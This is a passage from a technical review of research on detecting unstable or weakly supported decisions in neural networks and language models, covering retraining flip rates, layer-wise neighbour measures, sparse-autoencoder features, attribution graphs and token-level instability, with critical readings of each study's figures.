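Late checkpoints from one training run tend to be similar. Rabanser compares the possible solutions to a landscape in which the good ones lie on low ground. A single run descends into one valley, and its late checkpoints all lie there, while separate runs can end in different valleys. Retraining the network from scratch therefore tests a decision's stability more thoroughly than comparing checkpoints does, but it takes far more computation.

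Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, retrained models that estimate a patient's risk. A doctor might treat patients whose estimated risk is above some threshold, so a different estimate can mean a different treatment. They trained each model 100 times and measured the *decision flip rate*, the share of all pairs of trained models that disagree about a patient:

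flip rate(*x*) = (number of pairs that disagree) / (*B*(*B* − 1)/2)

If 90 of 100 models recommend treatment and ten do not, 900 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 18%. An even split gives 50.5%, the maximum for 100 models. The label change rate instead compares every altered network with the one in use. If a hospital used one of the ten models in the minority, about 90% of the others would disagree with it, but the flip rate would still be 18%. The flip rate measures how much a patient's treatment depends on chance in training, but it doesn't show whether the hospital's own model is in the minority.

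Miller and Blume also measured the width of the range that contains the middle 95% of a patient's risk estimates. Their simulation drew 500 new training cases for each run. For patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%, this range was 26 percentage points wide for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and 49 points wide for a neural network with two hidden layers. Yet the two kinds of model had almost the same average accuracy, 73.4% and 73.0%. With 5,000 training cases, the ranges narrowed to 8 and 15 points.

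Miller and Blume then kept the training data fixed and changed only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. With 500 training cases, the range for the two-layer network was 14 points wide, compared with 49 points with new data. The seed therefore mattered much less than the data in this case, although Miller and Blume describe the variation from the two sources as comparable.

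A decision can be stable even when the estimates behind it vary widely. Miller and Blume also used records from GUSTO-I, a clinical trial of heart attack treatments in which 7% of patients died within 30 days. The decision threshold was a risk of about 7%. The neural network's estimates varied most for high-risk patients, but much of this variation was above the threshold and so didn't change the decision. Decisions flipped mostly for patients close to the threshold.

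Even a small change to the training data can have a large effect on a network's decisions. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) removes single cases from the training data of a neural network that assigns causes of death from interviews. Combining several networks into an ensemble reduced the average instability score from 0.155 to 0.011, while accuracy hardly changed (58.1% and 59.0%). But the highest score fell only from 0.986 to 0.908, so a few decisions apparently remained very unstable.

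These two studies measure how much decisions vary, but they don't test whether the unstable decisions are more often wrong. That evidence is needed to use instability as a trigger for rechecking. Retraining a network 100 times is also practical only for small models like these.

### Following a decision through the layers

In *A Framework for Uncertainty Quantification Based on Nearest Neighbors Across Layers*, Font, Jorro-Aragoneses and Alaíz (2025) look for instability within a single run of the network. Their method, like Papernot and McDaniel's nearest-neighbour method, finds the training examples with the most similar activity in each layer. It then compares the layers with one another.

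*Decision Change* tracks the most common class among these neighbours and records a change whenever it differs from the most common class in the previous layer. *Layer Uncertainty* measures how mixed the neighbours are within one layer, using entropy:

*H* = −Σ*_c* *p_c* log *p_c*

where *p_c* is the share of neighbours that belong to class *c*. The entropy is zero when all neighbours belong to one class and rises as they spread over more classes.

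In one of the paper's examples, the five nearest neighbours of a handwritten digit in the first layer are 8, 4, 8, 8 and 9, so the most common class is 8 and the entropy is 0.95. In the last layer they are 9, 9, 9, 9 and 7, so the most common class is 9 and the entropy is 0.50. The most common class changes, but the neighbours agree more. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, the neighbours belong to classes 6, 6, 0, 0 and 3 in the first layer and 5, 3, 2, 7 and 5 in the last. The entropy rises from 1.05 to 1.33, so the image looks more ambiguous in the last layer than in the first.

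A change of class between layers isn't necessarily a bad sign, since later layers are supposed to improve on earlier ones. Font and colleagues therefore give the values for every layer to a logistic regression, which learns from labelled examples how much each layer should count. They tested it with a small network that was right on 98.4% of handwritten digits and 60.8% of CIFAR-10 photographs:

| Trigger score | AUROC, digits | AUROC, CIFAR-10 |
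|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 0.900 | 0.713 |
| Decision Change | 0.837 | 0.711 |
| Layer Uncertainty | 0.926 | 0.723 |
| Decision Change and Layer Uncertainty | 0.928 | 0.735 |
| All three | 0.929 | 0.738 |

Decision Change, the measure of stability, was no better than softmax on CIFAR-10 and clearly worse on the digits. Layer Uncertainty was slightly better than softmax on both, and combining the measures improved the results a little further.

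For the digits, the gain in AUROC doesn't mean that the flags are more useful. Font and colleagues also report precision, the share of flagged decisions that are really wrong, averaged across thresholds. This average was 34.0% for softmax alone and 27.9% for all three scores together, although the paper's text describes the combination as an improvement. Neither the gain in AUROC nor this drop is very certain, because the test set contained only about 32 errors. On CIFAR-10, where errors were common, the combination raised the average from 55.5% to 58.0%.

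The network runs only once per decision, but the method then compares the network's activity in every layer with that of every stored training example. For the digits, this takes 60,000 comparisons per layer. Font and colleagues suggested faster approximate searches but did not test them.

### Do the contributions keep their sign?

In *Signed Evidence Flow*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) measure how stable the contributions behind a decision are by checking whether each feature still pushes the decision in the same direction after a disturbance. Their features are input variables, such as the measurements in a patient's record. The same formula could be applied to channels inside a network, but they did not test this.

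If feature *j* contributes *Eⱼ* to the score, its *sign stability* is the share of disturbances under which *Eⱼ* keeps its sign. The stability of the whole decision is an average that gives more weight to features with larger contributions:

Stab = Σ*ⱼ* |*Eⱼ*| Stab*ⱼ* / Σ*ⱼ* |*Eⱼ*|

Suppose three features behave as follows when the model is retrained 40 times on resampled data:

| Feature | Contribution | Refits with the same sign | Sign stability |
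|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 40 of 40 | 1.00 |
| Second | 1.0 | 30 of 40 | 0.75 |
| Third | −0.5 | 20 of 40 | 0.50 |

The weighted average is (2.0 × 1.00 + 1.0 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.50) / 3.5, or about 0.86, compared with an unweighted average of 0.75. The weighting makes sense because a feature with a contribution near zero can easily change sign without affecting the decision.

Sign stability does not measure changes in size, however. If the first feature's contribution fell from 2.0 to 0.1, its support would almost disappear, but its sign would stay the same. The decision can even flip without any contribution changing sign. For example, contributions of 2.0, 1.0 and −2.5 add up to 0.5, but if they shift to 1.8, 0.8 and −2.8, the total becomes −0.2.

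Opoku and Banahene deal with this second case by also measuring *conflict*, which is high when support and opposition are both large:

conflict = 2 × min(support, opposition) / (support + opposition)

For contributions of 2.0, 1.0 and −2.5, the support is 3.0 and the opposition 2.5, so the conflict is 5.0/5.5, or 0.91. The decision provably can't flip if the absolute changes in the contributions add up to less than the margin. In this example they add up to 0.7 and the margin is 0.5, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

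To see how useful each measure is, Opoku and Banahene sent the most suspicious 30% of predictions to review and measured the error rate among the rest. They used four small datasets, each with 50 random splits into training and test data. Before any review, the error rate was 2.7%. Choosing cases by sign stability lowered it to 1.1%, by conflict to 0.3%, and by the model's ordinary confidence to about 0.1%. A score that combined conflict and stability also gave 0.3%, so stability added nothing noticeable to conflict. Sign stability was the weakest signal here, although these datasets are easy, which favours confidence.

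Refitting also took the most computing time. Forty refits took 30 to 39 times as long as training and scoring the model once. Even with 40 independent refits, the paper's general bound guarantees only that the estimate is within about 0.21 of the true sign stability, with 95% probability. Guaranteeing that it is within 0.05, with the same probability, would take about 740 refits. The bound is conservative, and the estimate is usually closer for features that are very stable or very unstable.

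### Asking a language model several times

Random sampling gives language models a convenient built-in source of disturbance. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word, and the program running it usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. Running the same prompt again can therefore produce different reasoning and a different answer.

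Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, ran each prompt five times, extracted the final answers and took the most common one as the model's decision. They measured instability as the entropy of the five answers, using the same formula as Layer Uncertainty but with *p_c* as the share of runs that gave answer *c*. The entropy is 0 if all five agree, 0.50 if four agree and one differs, 0.67 if they split three to two, and 1.61 if all five differ. The measure is coarse because five runs allow only seven values.

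They tested four models released in 2024 and 2025 on 130 prompts: 50 school mathematics problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 instructions with a formal constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits. This gave 520 combinations of prompt and model.

| Model | Errors in 130 prompts | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 0.64 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 | 0.75 | 0.66–0.84 |
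| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 0.79 | 0.71–0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19 | 0.80 | 0.71–0.88 |

All five answers agreed in 421 of the 520 cases, and 9.5% of these decisions were wrong. Of the decisions in the other 99 cases, 61.6% were wrong. Flagging every disagreement would catch 61 of the 101 errors but also flag 38 of the 419 correct decisions. In the remaining 40 errors, the model gave the same wrong answer all five times.

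The AUROC varied widely by task, from 0.96 for the constraint prompts to 0.68 for the mathematics problems and 0.66 for the multiple-choice questions. But for the constraint prompts, Arana and colleagues used a program to check whether each response met the constraint, and measured the entropy of these verdicts rather than of the responses themselves. Their measure therefore relied on knowing whether each response was correct, which a user normally doesn't. A user who has such a program can reject the bad responses without measuring their instability.

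This may also explain the differences between models. Arana and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's low AUROC to its high accuracy, which left few errors to detect. But GPT-4o also made no errors on the constraint prompts, where errors were easiest to catch. Each of the other models made about ten there, which is about half of Claude Sonnet's 19 errors. The AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.68 are probably a better guide to how well answer entropy works on ordinary questions.

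Arana and colleagues found that answer entropy performs about as well as *semantic entropy*, an established measure that groups responses by meaning before calculating entropy. This comparison adds little because they grouped the responses by exact match, which they acknowledge makes the two measures functionally equivalent on such tasks. They did not compare answer entropy with the probabilities that the model assigns to its answers. Using those probabilities would require access to more than the text, but it wouldn't require five runs.

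*UTS at PsyDefDetect* (2026) reports a similar overall pattern in a system of several language-model agents that classifies psychological defence mechanisms in text. On the training set, stable predictions were right 73.0% of the time and unstable ones 39.2%. For four of the rarer classes, however, the unstable predictions were more accurate.

### What counts as a change that should not matter?

A decision can be stable under one disturbance and unstable under another, so a stability score is meaningful only for a specified disturbance. Choosing a disturbance also assumes that it should not change the decision, and this assumption can be wrong.

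The label change rate assumes that small changes to the weights are irrelevant if the altered network is still accurate. Wu and colleagues measured that accuracy as an average over all classes. An altered network could pass this check even if it had become much worse at recognising a few of the 100 classes, and correct decisions in those classes would then look unstable. Checkpoint disagreement can also make correct decisions on unusual examples look unstable. If the network learns to recognise a rare kind of image only near the end of training, many late checkpoints will disagree with the final answer.

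Using retraining to measure stability means assuming that the result shouldn't depend on which patients happened to be in the training data. This is a reasonable standard of fairness for a medical decision, but a patient with a rare condition may get the right answer only if the data included someone similar. The instability then reflects a shortage of data. Rerunning the hospital's existing model wouldn't reveal the instability, because the same model normally gives the same estimate every time.

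Decision Change assumes that a well-supported input has neighbours of the same class from layer to layer. Early layers often respond to simple properties such as edges and colours, so an image's neighbours there may look similar without showing the same kind of object. The logistic regression can learn to ignore these layers, but only with enough labelled errors.

Measuring stability by sampling a language model five times assumes that all five runs should reach the same answer. That is true of a mathematics problem, but a request to name a colour has many good answers, so high entropy wouldn't indicate a mistake. Similarly, Arana and colleagues note that their measure may overestimate uncertainty when a question allows several correct wordings.

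When a monitor measures stability by changing the input, the changes it should use depend on the task. Moving a handwritten digit slightly to the left should not change its label, but turning it upside down can change a 6 into a 9. A monitor that treated this rotation as harmless would flag a 6 as unstable because the network had classified both versions correctly.

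## How can weak or wavering support be detected while a language model answers?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is a separate decision, so support for an answer can weaken partway through. Some detectors look for signs of weak or wavering support before the model writes anything, while others monitor the answer as the model writes it. Most use the model's internal features, which researchers must first extract.

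### Reading features from a language model

The simplest tool is a *linear probe*, a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activity in one layer. Researchers train it on examples with known labels, such as right and wrong answers. A successful probe shows that the activity carries information about errors, but the model may not use that information in its decisions.

A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't need labels. It is a helper network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of feature directions, with only a few features active at a time. Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, train theirs to minimise

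‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ*ᵢ* *fᵢ*(*x*)

where *x* is the layer's activity, *x̂* is the reconstruction and *fᵢ*(*x*) is the activation of feature *i*, which is never negative. The first term penalises an inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises activation, with λ setting the balance.

Suppose a layer's activity consists of two numbers, and the autoencoder has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activity (3, 4) exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The activations add up to 7 in the first description and 5 in the second, so training favours the second, which uses a single feature. Real autoencoders also have many more features than the layer has numbers, which makes such short descriptions possible.

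Each transformer layer contains a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). A *transcoder* learns to predict this block's output from its input using sparse features, and researchers can then put it in the block's place. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLP in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta language model with 8 billion weights, with a transcoder. Each transcoder has 131,072 features and keeps only the 128 strongest for each token.

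An *attribution graph* maps how these features influence one another and the output. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the most likely next tokens. Each arrow's weight measures how strongly one node influences another, so the weight of an arrow from a feature to an output token measures something close to feature strength.

These tools describe the model's activity approximately. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, a transcoder's features are only one possible description of that activity. A second transcoder trained from a different random start can find partly different features.

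### Predicting an unfaithful summary from the prompt

Suresh and colleagues tested whether features could predict that a model would invent details. They had Gemma 2B-IT, a small language model from Google, summarise 1,006 articles. A separate model scored each summary from 0 (faithful to the article) to 1 (mostly invented).

They then used sparse autoencoders to read five of Gemma's layers as it processed each article. They recorded each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, which gave 16,384 numbers per article in the layer that worked best. They predicted the summary's score with partial least squares, a form of linear regression that first compresses the inputs into a few combinations, in this case four.

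The features from layer 11 explained about 27% of the variation in scores for articles not used to fit the regression. They predicted whether a summary would score above or below the median with 73% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Features from layer 18, the last layer tested, did no better than chance.

Because this prediction uses only the prompt, a system could send a risky article to a better model or a person before Gemma starts writing. But every summary of the same article would get the same trigger score, including the good ones, because the signal measures how risky the article is rather than how well the model's features support a particular sentence. Some of the signal may also come from the article's length, since a longer article gives each feature more chances to reach a high maximum.

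Suresh and colleagues also tried the method on question answering. These are the AUROCs for layer 11 and for the best of the other detectors they tested:

| Questions | Features in the prompt | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 0.600 | 0.539 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 0.611 | 0.500 |
| TriviaQA | 0.708 | 0.689 |
| CoQA | 0.539 | 0.664 |

(TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, TriviaQA contains general knowledge questions, and CoQA asks about a passage that the model has in front of it. The written TruthfulQA answers are scored here by BLEU, a measure of word overlap with reference answers.)

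The paper concludes that the features outperform existing methods on everything except CoQA. However, their lead on TriviaQA is smaller than the variation between test folds, and the best other detector there was lexical similarity, which compares the wording of several sampled answers and so resembles decision stability. The comparison may also be too easy, because the perplexity detector may not have been working properly. Perplexity, a standard measure of how low a probability the model assigns to its own text, had an AUROC of 0.500 on CoQA with a standard deviation of 0.000 across ten folds, whereas even a useless score would normally vary a little by chance.

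The failure on CoQA is the most surprising, because answering questions about a passage resembles summarising an article more than answering trivia does. So a regression that works on summaries won't necessarily give a useful signal on other tasks that depend on a supplied text.

Suresh and colleagues also shuffled the words of ordinary texts and counted the active features in Pythia-160m, a very small language model. Shuffling increased the number of active features, by an average of 81 in layer 9. Shuffling larger blocks of words had a smaller effect. A monitor that treated a large number of active features as a sign of strong support would therefore rate nonsense above ordinary text. Part of the increase could come from the autoencoders, which were trained on ordinary text and might need more features to describe unfamiliar activity.

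A further experiment tested whether the features contribute to the invented details. It set the ten features in layer 11 that mattered most to the prediction to zero while Gemma read the 252 articles with the worst summaries. The average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. One original summary listed the football manager Thomas Tuchel as a midfielder, although the article never mentioned him, and the new summary left him out.

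An average of 0.72 still means that most of these summaries were poor. Some of the improvement may also be due to selection. The articles were chosen because their first summaries were terrible, and almost any change to the model's activity produces a different summary, which will probably score better. Setting ten random features to zero would show how large this effect is.

### Checking each step of a chain of reasoning

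A language model often writes out its reasoning before it gives an answer, and a single wrong step can ruin everything after it. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that examines these steps one by one. It works as follows:

1. The model, with transcoders in place of its MLP blocks, processes a reasoning step.
2. At the last token of the step, a program traces influence backwards from up to ten likely next tokens, through the active features, to the words of the prompt.
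3. The program prunes the graph, keeping the nodes and arrows that account for most of the influence on the output (80%, for example).
4. A classifier uses numerical properties of the graph to estimate whether the step is wrong.

The classifier uses gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained to reduce the errors of the ones before it. It doesn't know what any feature means. It receives only summary statistics, and Zhao and colleagues measured their importance by leaving out one group at a time on arithmetic problems:

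| Group left out | Examples | AUROC without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.925 |
| Overall statistics | Number of active features; probability and entropy of the next token | 0.896 |
| Feature statistics | Average and highest activation; average influence; active features in each layer | 0.883 |
| Connections | Density of arrows; hubs; shortest path from prompt to output | 0.909 |

Performance fell most without the feature statistics and least without the connections. So although the method builds a graph, much of its signal comes from how strong the features are.

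The detector was trained on steps that the model itself had written while evaluating logical expressions made of "true" and "false", evaluating arithmetic expressions, and solving school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection. For the first two tasks, Zhao and colleagues kept a label only if a larger language model and a program agreed on it. The GSM8K labels came from the larger model alone. They also discarded everything after the first wrong step in each solution, because a later step can be correct arithmetic on a wrong number. The detector's performance on those later steps is therefore unknown.

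The next table gives the AUROC for each combination of training and test data. The last column gives the best result among methods that use only the output or simple measurements of the hidden activity.

| Tested on | Trained on logic | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on all three | Best simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.759 | 0.616 | 0.458 | 0.652 | 0.588 |
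| Arithmetic | 0.696 | 0.925 | 0.551 | 0.905 | 0.765 |
| GSM8K | 0.444 | 0.570 | 0.702 | 0.706 | 0.626 |

A detector trained on the same task beats the simpler methods every time. The logic result is the least certain because only about 0.2% of those steps were wrong, leaving roughly 50 errors in the test set.

Detectors transfer poorly between tasks. One trained on logic does worse than guessing on GSM8K, and training on arithmetic helps little, even though GSM8K problems involve a lot of arithmetic. Training on all three tasks fixes most of this, but only because the detector has then seen errors from each task. Using the detector on legal questions would presumably require labelled errors from legal questions.

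Linear probes did badly in this comparison, with AUROCs between 0.529 and 0.559. Their best layer for two of the tasks was the embedding layer, which represents the tokens before the model has processed them, so the probes evidently detected almost nothing about the reasoning. The probes used activity averaged over the whole step, which may have hidden errors that depend on a single token. A plain logistic regression on the graph statistics did about as well as gradient boosting, so the advantage over the probes comes from the statistics rather than a more complex classifier.

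Wrong steps are so rare that even the arithmetic detector would raise many false alarms. To catch 95% of wrong steps, it has to flag 37% of correct ones. About 120 of every 10,000 arithmetic steps are wrong, so it would catch 114 errors and flag nearly 3,700 correct steps. On GSM8K, catching 95% of wrong steps means flagging 80% of correct ones, so rechecking every step would be almost as easy.

When Zhao and colleagues plotted the graph statistics, the wrong steps formed a dense cluster inside the wider spread of correct ones. Many wrong steps therefore had statistics similar to those of correct steps, while some correct steps had statistics unlike those of any wrong step. This may make the detector better at confirming that a step is correct than at identifying a wrong one.

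Building the graphs at the last token *before* each step lowered the AUROC for arithmetic from 0.925 to 0.860, so the finished step adds useful information. For GSM8K, the AUROC was almost the same before the step (0.703) and after it (0.702), so the detector may be detecting that a difficult step is coming rather than that the model has just made a mistake. This would still be useful for deciding when to slow down, but it's weaker evidence that wrong reasoning produces a distinct pattern in the graph.

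The method also requires a lot of computation. Training the transcoders took 32 high-end processors, and the system needs a new graph for every step. Zhao and colleagues say it takes orders of magnitude more computation than simpler checks, and they present it as a scientific tool rather than a practical monitor. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* by Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), released the same month, also combines interpretability techniques into a causal map of a model's reasoning. It aims to explain where false statements originate.

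### Correcting a step by changing one feature

In two examples, Zhao and colleagues also changed the feature that seemed responsible for the error. The first problem was 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). The model correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7. The detector flagged this step, and the graph contained a very active feature in the last layer that usually responds to multiplication. The researchers reran the model up to that point with the feature set to zero. It then added 14 and 7 and reached the correct answer, 147.

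In the second problem, −(5 + (4 × 9)), the model reached 41 but then subtracted it from −1 and got −42. This time the analysis suggested that a multiplication feature was too weak. When that feature was amplified, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and got −41.

The same kind of feature was too strong in one error and too weak in the other. An alarm that triggers when the "multiplication" feature is weak would have caught only the second error, so a monitor needs an estimate of how strong the feature should be at a given point in the problem.

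The examples show that these features influence the choice of operation. They provide much less evidence about the detector's statistics, because a researcher had to interpret the graph, form a hypothesis about the error and decide which way to push the feature. Turning off the multiplication feature makes addition more likely whether or not addition is correct. Two successes are also too few to establish a repair rate, and measuring the damage rate would require applying the same intervention to correct steps that the detector had flagged by mistake.

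### Familiar names and missing facts

A language model can also give a confident answer when it has little knowledge to support it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to study how this can happen in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

They asked each model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. If the model got at least two facts about an entity right, they classed the entity as known, and if it got every fact wrong, they classed it as unknown. For each feature, they then calculated a separation score:

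separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

A feature that is active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.85, the difference between the two rates. The researchers reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown names. To find a feature that works for all four kinds of entity, they took each feature's lowest score across the four kinds and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest.

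The best features were in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma model, one is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while another is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The unknown-name features were also more active on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, which suggests that they respond to unfamiliarity beyond the names in the original test.

Ferrando and colleagues then changed these features in the chat version of the smaller Gemma model. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline nearly every question about unknown entities, and in one example it also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. When they strengthened the known-name feature, the model invented an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, although on average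 this feature reduced refusals only slightly. These effects required adding a vector about twice as large as the model's normal activity at that layer, and they were weaker in the two larger models.

In 2025, Anthropic described a related mechanism in its Claude 3.5 Haiku model. Features that lead to a refusal such as "I don't know" are active by default, and known-entity features suppress them. Anthropic's researchers suggest that many invented answers come from wrongly suppressing the refusal.

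Suppose a user asks for the birthplace of a moderately famous chess player. The name is familiar enough to activate the known-entity features, which suppress the refusal. But the model has seen the name mainly in tournament results and has no reliable information about the birthplace. It still has to produce some token after "was born in", and a plausible city gets the highest score. The model answers fluently and without a warning, even though nothing specific supports the city.

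A monitor that counted known-entity features as support would rate this answer as well supported. To avoid this mistake, it would have to measure the features for the birthplace separately from those for the name. The known-entity results don't show how well this would work, because Ferrando and colleagues discarded the entities that fell between their two classes. The mistake is probably most common with names that a model recognises but has learned only one fact about. Ferrando and colleagues also report features that seem to represent uncertainty and predict wrong answers, and these may be a better starting point for a trigger score.

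### Instability from one token to the next

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, look for instability using only next-token probabilities. Their measure needs a single run, unlike answer entropy, which compares several complete answers. Because it doesn't use internal features, it can work through an interface that reveals only the most likely tokens and their probabilities.

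At each step *t*, they keep the 50 likeliest tokens and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. They then calculate two quantities from this distribution, *pₜ*. The first is its entropy, *Hₜ*, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. The second is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the distribution has changed since the previous step:

*Dₜ* = ½ KL(*pₜ* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*pₜ*₋₁ ‖ *m*)

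Here *m* is the average of the two distributions, and KL(*p* ‖ *m*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log(*p*(*x*)/*m*(*x*)). The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and log 2 (about 0.69) if they have no tokens in common. The instability at step *t* is *Iₜ* = *Dₜ* + *Hₜ*, and the trigger score for the answer is the highest *Iₜ*.

Suppose a model writes "New York" with complete certainty, giving "New" a probability of 1 and then "York" a probability of 1. The entropy at "York" is 0, but the two distributions don't overlap, so *D* is 0.69 and the instability is also 0.69. If the model had instead given four tokens equal probability after "New", the entropy would be 1.39 and the instability 2.08. *D* would still be 0.69, so the entire difference comes from entropy.

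The score combining entropy and divergence mostly measures the most uncertain moment in the answer. On 300 GSM8K problems with Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, it had an AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.650 for entropy alone and 0.511 for divergence alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that keeping only 50 tokens makes the divergence less informative. A simpler explanation is that the most likely token changes at almost every step of normal, confident writing, so nearly every answer contains a divergence close to the maximum.

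On the full GSM8K test set of 1,319 problems, AUROC ranged from 0.643 to 0.714 across six models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights. On HotpotQA, whose 7,405 questions require facts from more than one passage, it ranged from 0.568 to 0.675. The highest AUROC in any of the paper's tables is 0.741, for random sampling on the 300 problems, although its conclusion gives an upper figure of 0.78. The signal is weaker if a monitor has to decide within the first 50 tokens, with AUROC falling from 0.692 to 0.598 for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K.

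The position of the peak also matters. In a separate run of 100 problems, Chen and colleagues divided the answers according to where the highest instability occurred:

| Position of the peak | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 57 | 46% |
| Second quarter | 29 | 35% |
| Second half | 14 | 14% |

They attribute this to timing. If the model changes course early, it has many tokens left to settle on a new approach, carry a corrected number through the calculation and state the result. A late change leaves few tokens for these steps. They call early instability corrective and late instability destructive.

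The late group contains only 14 answers, two of them correct, so its 14% accuracy is a rough figure. But the pattern also holds within the first 50 tokens alone. Of the answers that peaked in the first quarter of that window, 54% were correct, compared with 28% of those that peaked in the second half. This makes it less likely that late peaks are associated with wrong answers only because the answer was about to end.

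An early peak in uncertainty may have an explanation other than recovery. A model can begin a solution in many equally good ways, such as "To find", "First" or "Let's". On an easy problem, this choice may be the most uncertain point in the answer, while on a hard problem the model may be more uncertain about a later calculation. An early peak would then indicate an easy problem rather than a successful correction. This could be tested by checking whether the model was heading for a wrong answer before the peak.

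On ReClor, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, the instability score had an AUROC of 0.054, which means that correct answers almost always looked more unstable than wrong ones. The model got only 8 of 300 questions right, partly because the scoring accepted only short answers in the first line, so this result may depend as much on formatting as on reasoning. Still, it shows that a threshold chosen on mathematics problems could flag correct answers and miss wrong ones on other tasks.

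Chen and colleagues offer their measure as a diagnosis and propose no correction. It takes little computation, which makes it a useful baseline for more elaborate detectors. On GSM8K with Llama 3.1 8B, it reaches an AUROC of 0.692 from token probabilities, while the attribution graphs reach 0.702. The first figure is for whole answers and the second for single steps, so comparing them doesn't show which method is better. Running both on the same decisions would show whether the graphs are worth the much greater computation they require.

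## Which errors do these signals catch, and which do they miss?

A network already computes softmax confidence for every decision, so an internal signal is worth measuring only if it catches errors that softmax confidence misses. Many researchers, including Wu and colleagues in their test of conductance, don't check whether it does.

### Does internal support add anything to output confidence?

The broadest comparison, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022), favours softmax. It tested confidence scores from several research fields on six image collections. Some test images resembled the training images, while others were corrupted, showed unfamiliar subtypes of known classes or belonged to new classes. No score from the literature beat softmax across this range. A softmax score was the best or close to the best on every kind of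 test image except those from new classes.

Some of the other scores measure a form of instability. In Monte Carlo dropout, a program runs the network many times on the same image (50 times here), switching off different units at random each time. It can then use either the disagreement between runs or the average softmax probability as the trigger score. With one of the two network designs, the average did better on ordinary test images from all six collections than either the disagreement or the softmax probability from a single run.

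*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reports a similar result for medical images. None of the more advanced scores it covers, including some that use intermediate layers, consistently beat softmax.

Rounding can make softmax look worse than it is. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability very close to 1 rounds to exactly 1. With two classes, this happens whenever the margin is above about 17, so decisions with margins of 18 and 30 get the same probability. Jaeger and colleagues found that rounding lowered the AUROC of softmax on CIFAR-10 from 0.949 at 64 bits to 0.859 at 32 bits for a vision transformer, an image network built like a language model. An internal signal with an AUROC of 0.90 would score above softmax at 32 bits but below it at 64 bits.

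*Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) reports that internal activity detects errors much better than confidence scores do, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.50 to 0.55. This baseline is surprisingly weak, since softmax scored between 0.80 and 0.96 on ordinary images in Jaeger and colleagues' study. The 0.79 also has a reported spread of ±0.25. The method looks for unsteady activity across layers, but right and wrong decisions differed by only about 0.16 standard deviations on average. If both groups followed normal distributions with equal spread, that difference alone would give an AUROC of about 0.55. The rest of the advantage would have to come from the trained detector, which combines many such measurements.

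In object detection, a network draws a box around each object and labels it. In *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026) trained two estimators to predict whether a box was wrong and in what way. One used the detector's outputs and the box's position and size, and the other also used internal features. The second identified errors better in 15 of 16 conditions. These conditions combine two image collections, two pairs of random seeds and four stages of training, so they aren't 16 independent tests.

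The benefit depended on the type of error:

| Type of error | Conditions in which internal features helped |
|---|---|
| Box drawn around background | 16 of 16 |
| Second box for the same object | 16 of 16 |
| Badly placed box | 16 of 16 |
| Wrong class and badly placed box | 12 of 16 |
| Wrong class only | 2 of 16 |

Internal features rarely helped catch the last type of error, a wrong class, which is the only type an ordinary classifier makes. This is probably because the detector's output already includes a score for the class, but gives less direct evidence about whether a box is a duplicate or in the wrong place. This suggests that internal features are most useful for errors that the output doesn't measure.

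Adding the features also rarely improved the accuracy of the estimated probabilities, doing so in only 4 of 16 conditions. Nakaya and colleagues measured this accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability of an error and what happened (1 for an error, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. An estimator can rank boxes well and still have a poor Brier score. Suppose it gives a wrong box a 90% chance of being wrong and a correct box an 80% chance. The ranking is perfect, but the score is (0.01 + 0.64)/2, or about 0.33. Giving both boxes a 50% chance would score 0.25, even though it doesn't rank them. The internal features were therefore more useful for choosing which boxes to check first than for estimating how many of them were wrong.

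### Why internal signals often repeat softmax

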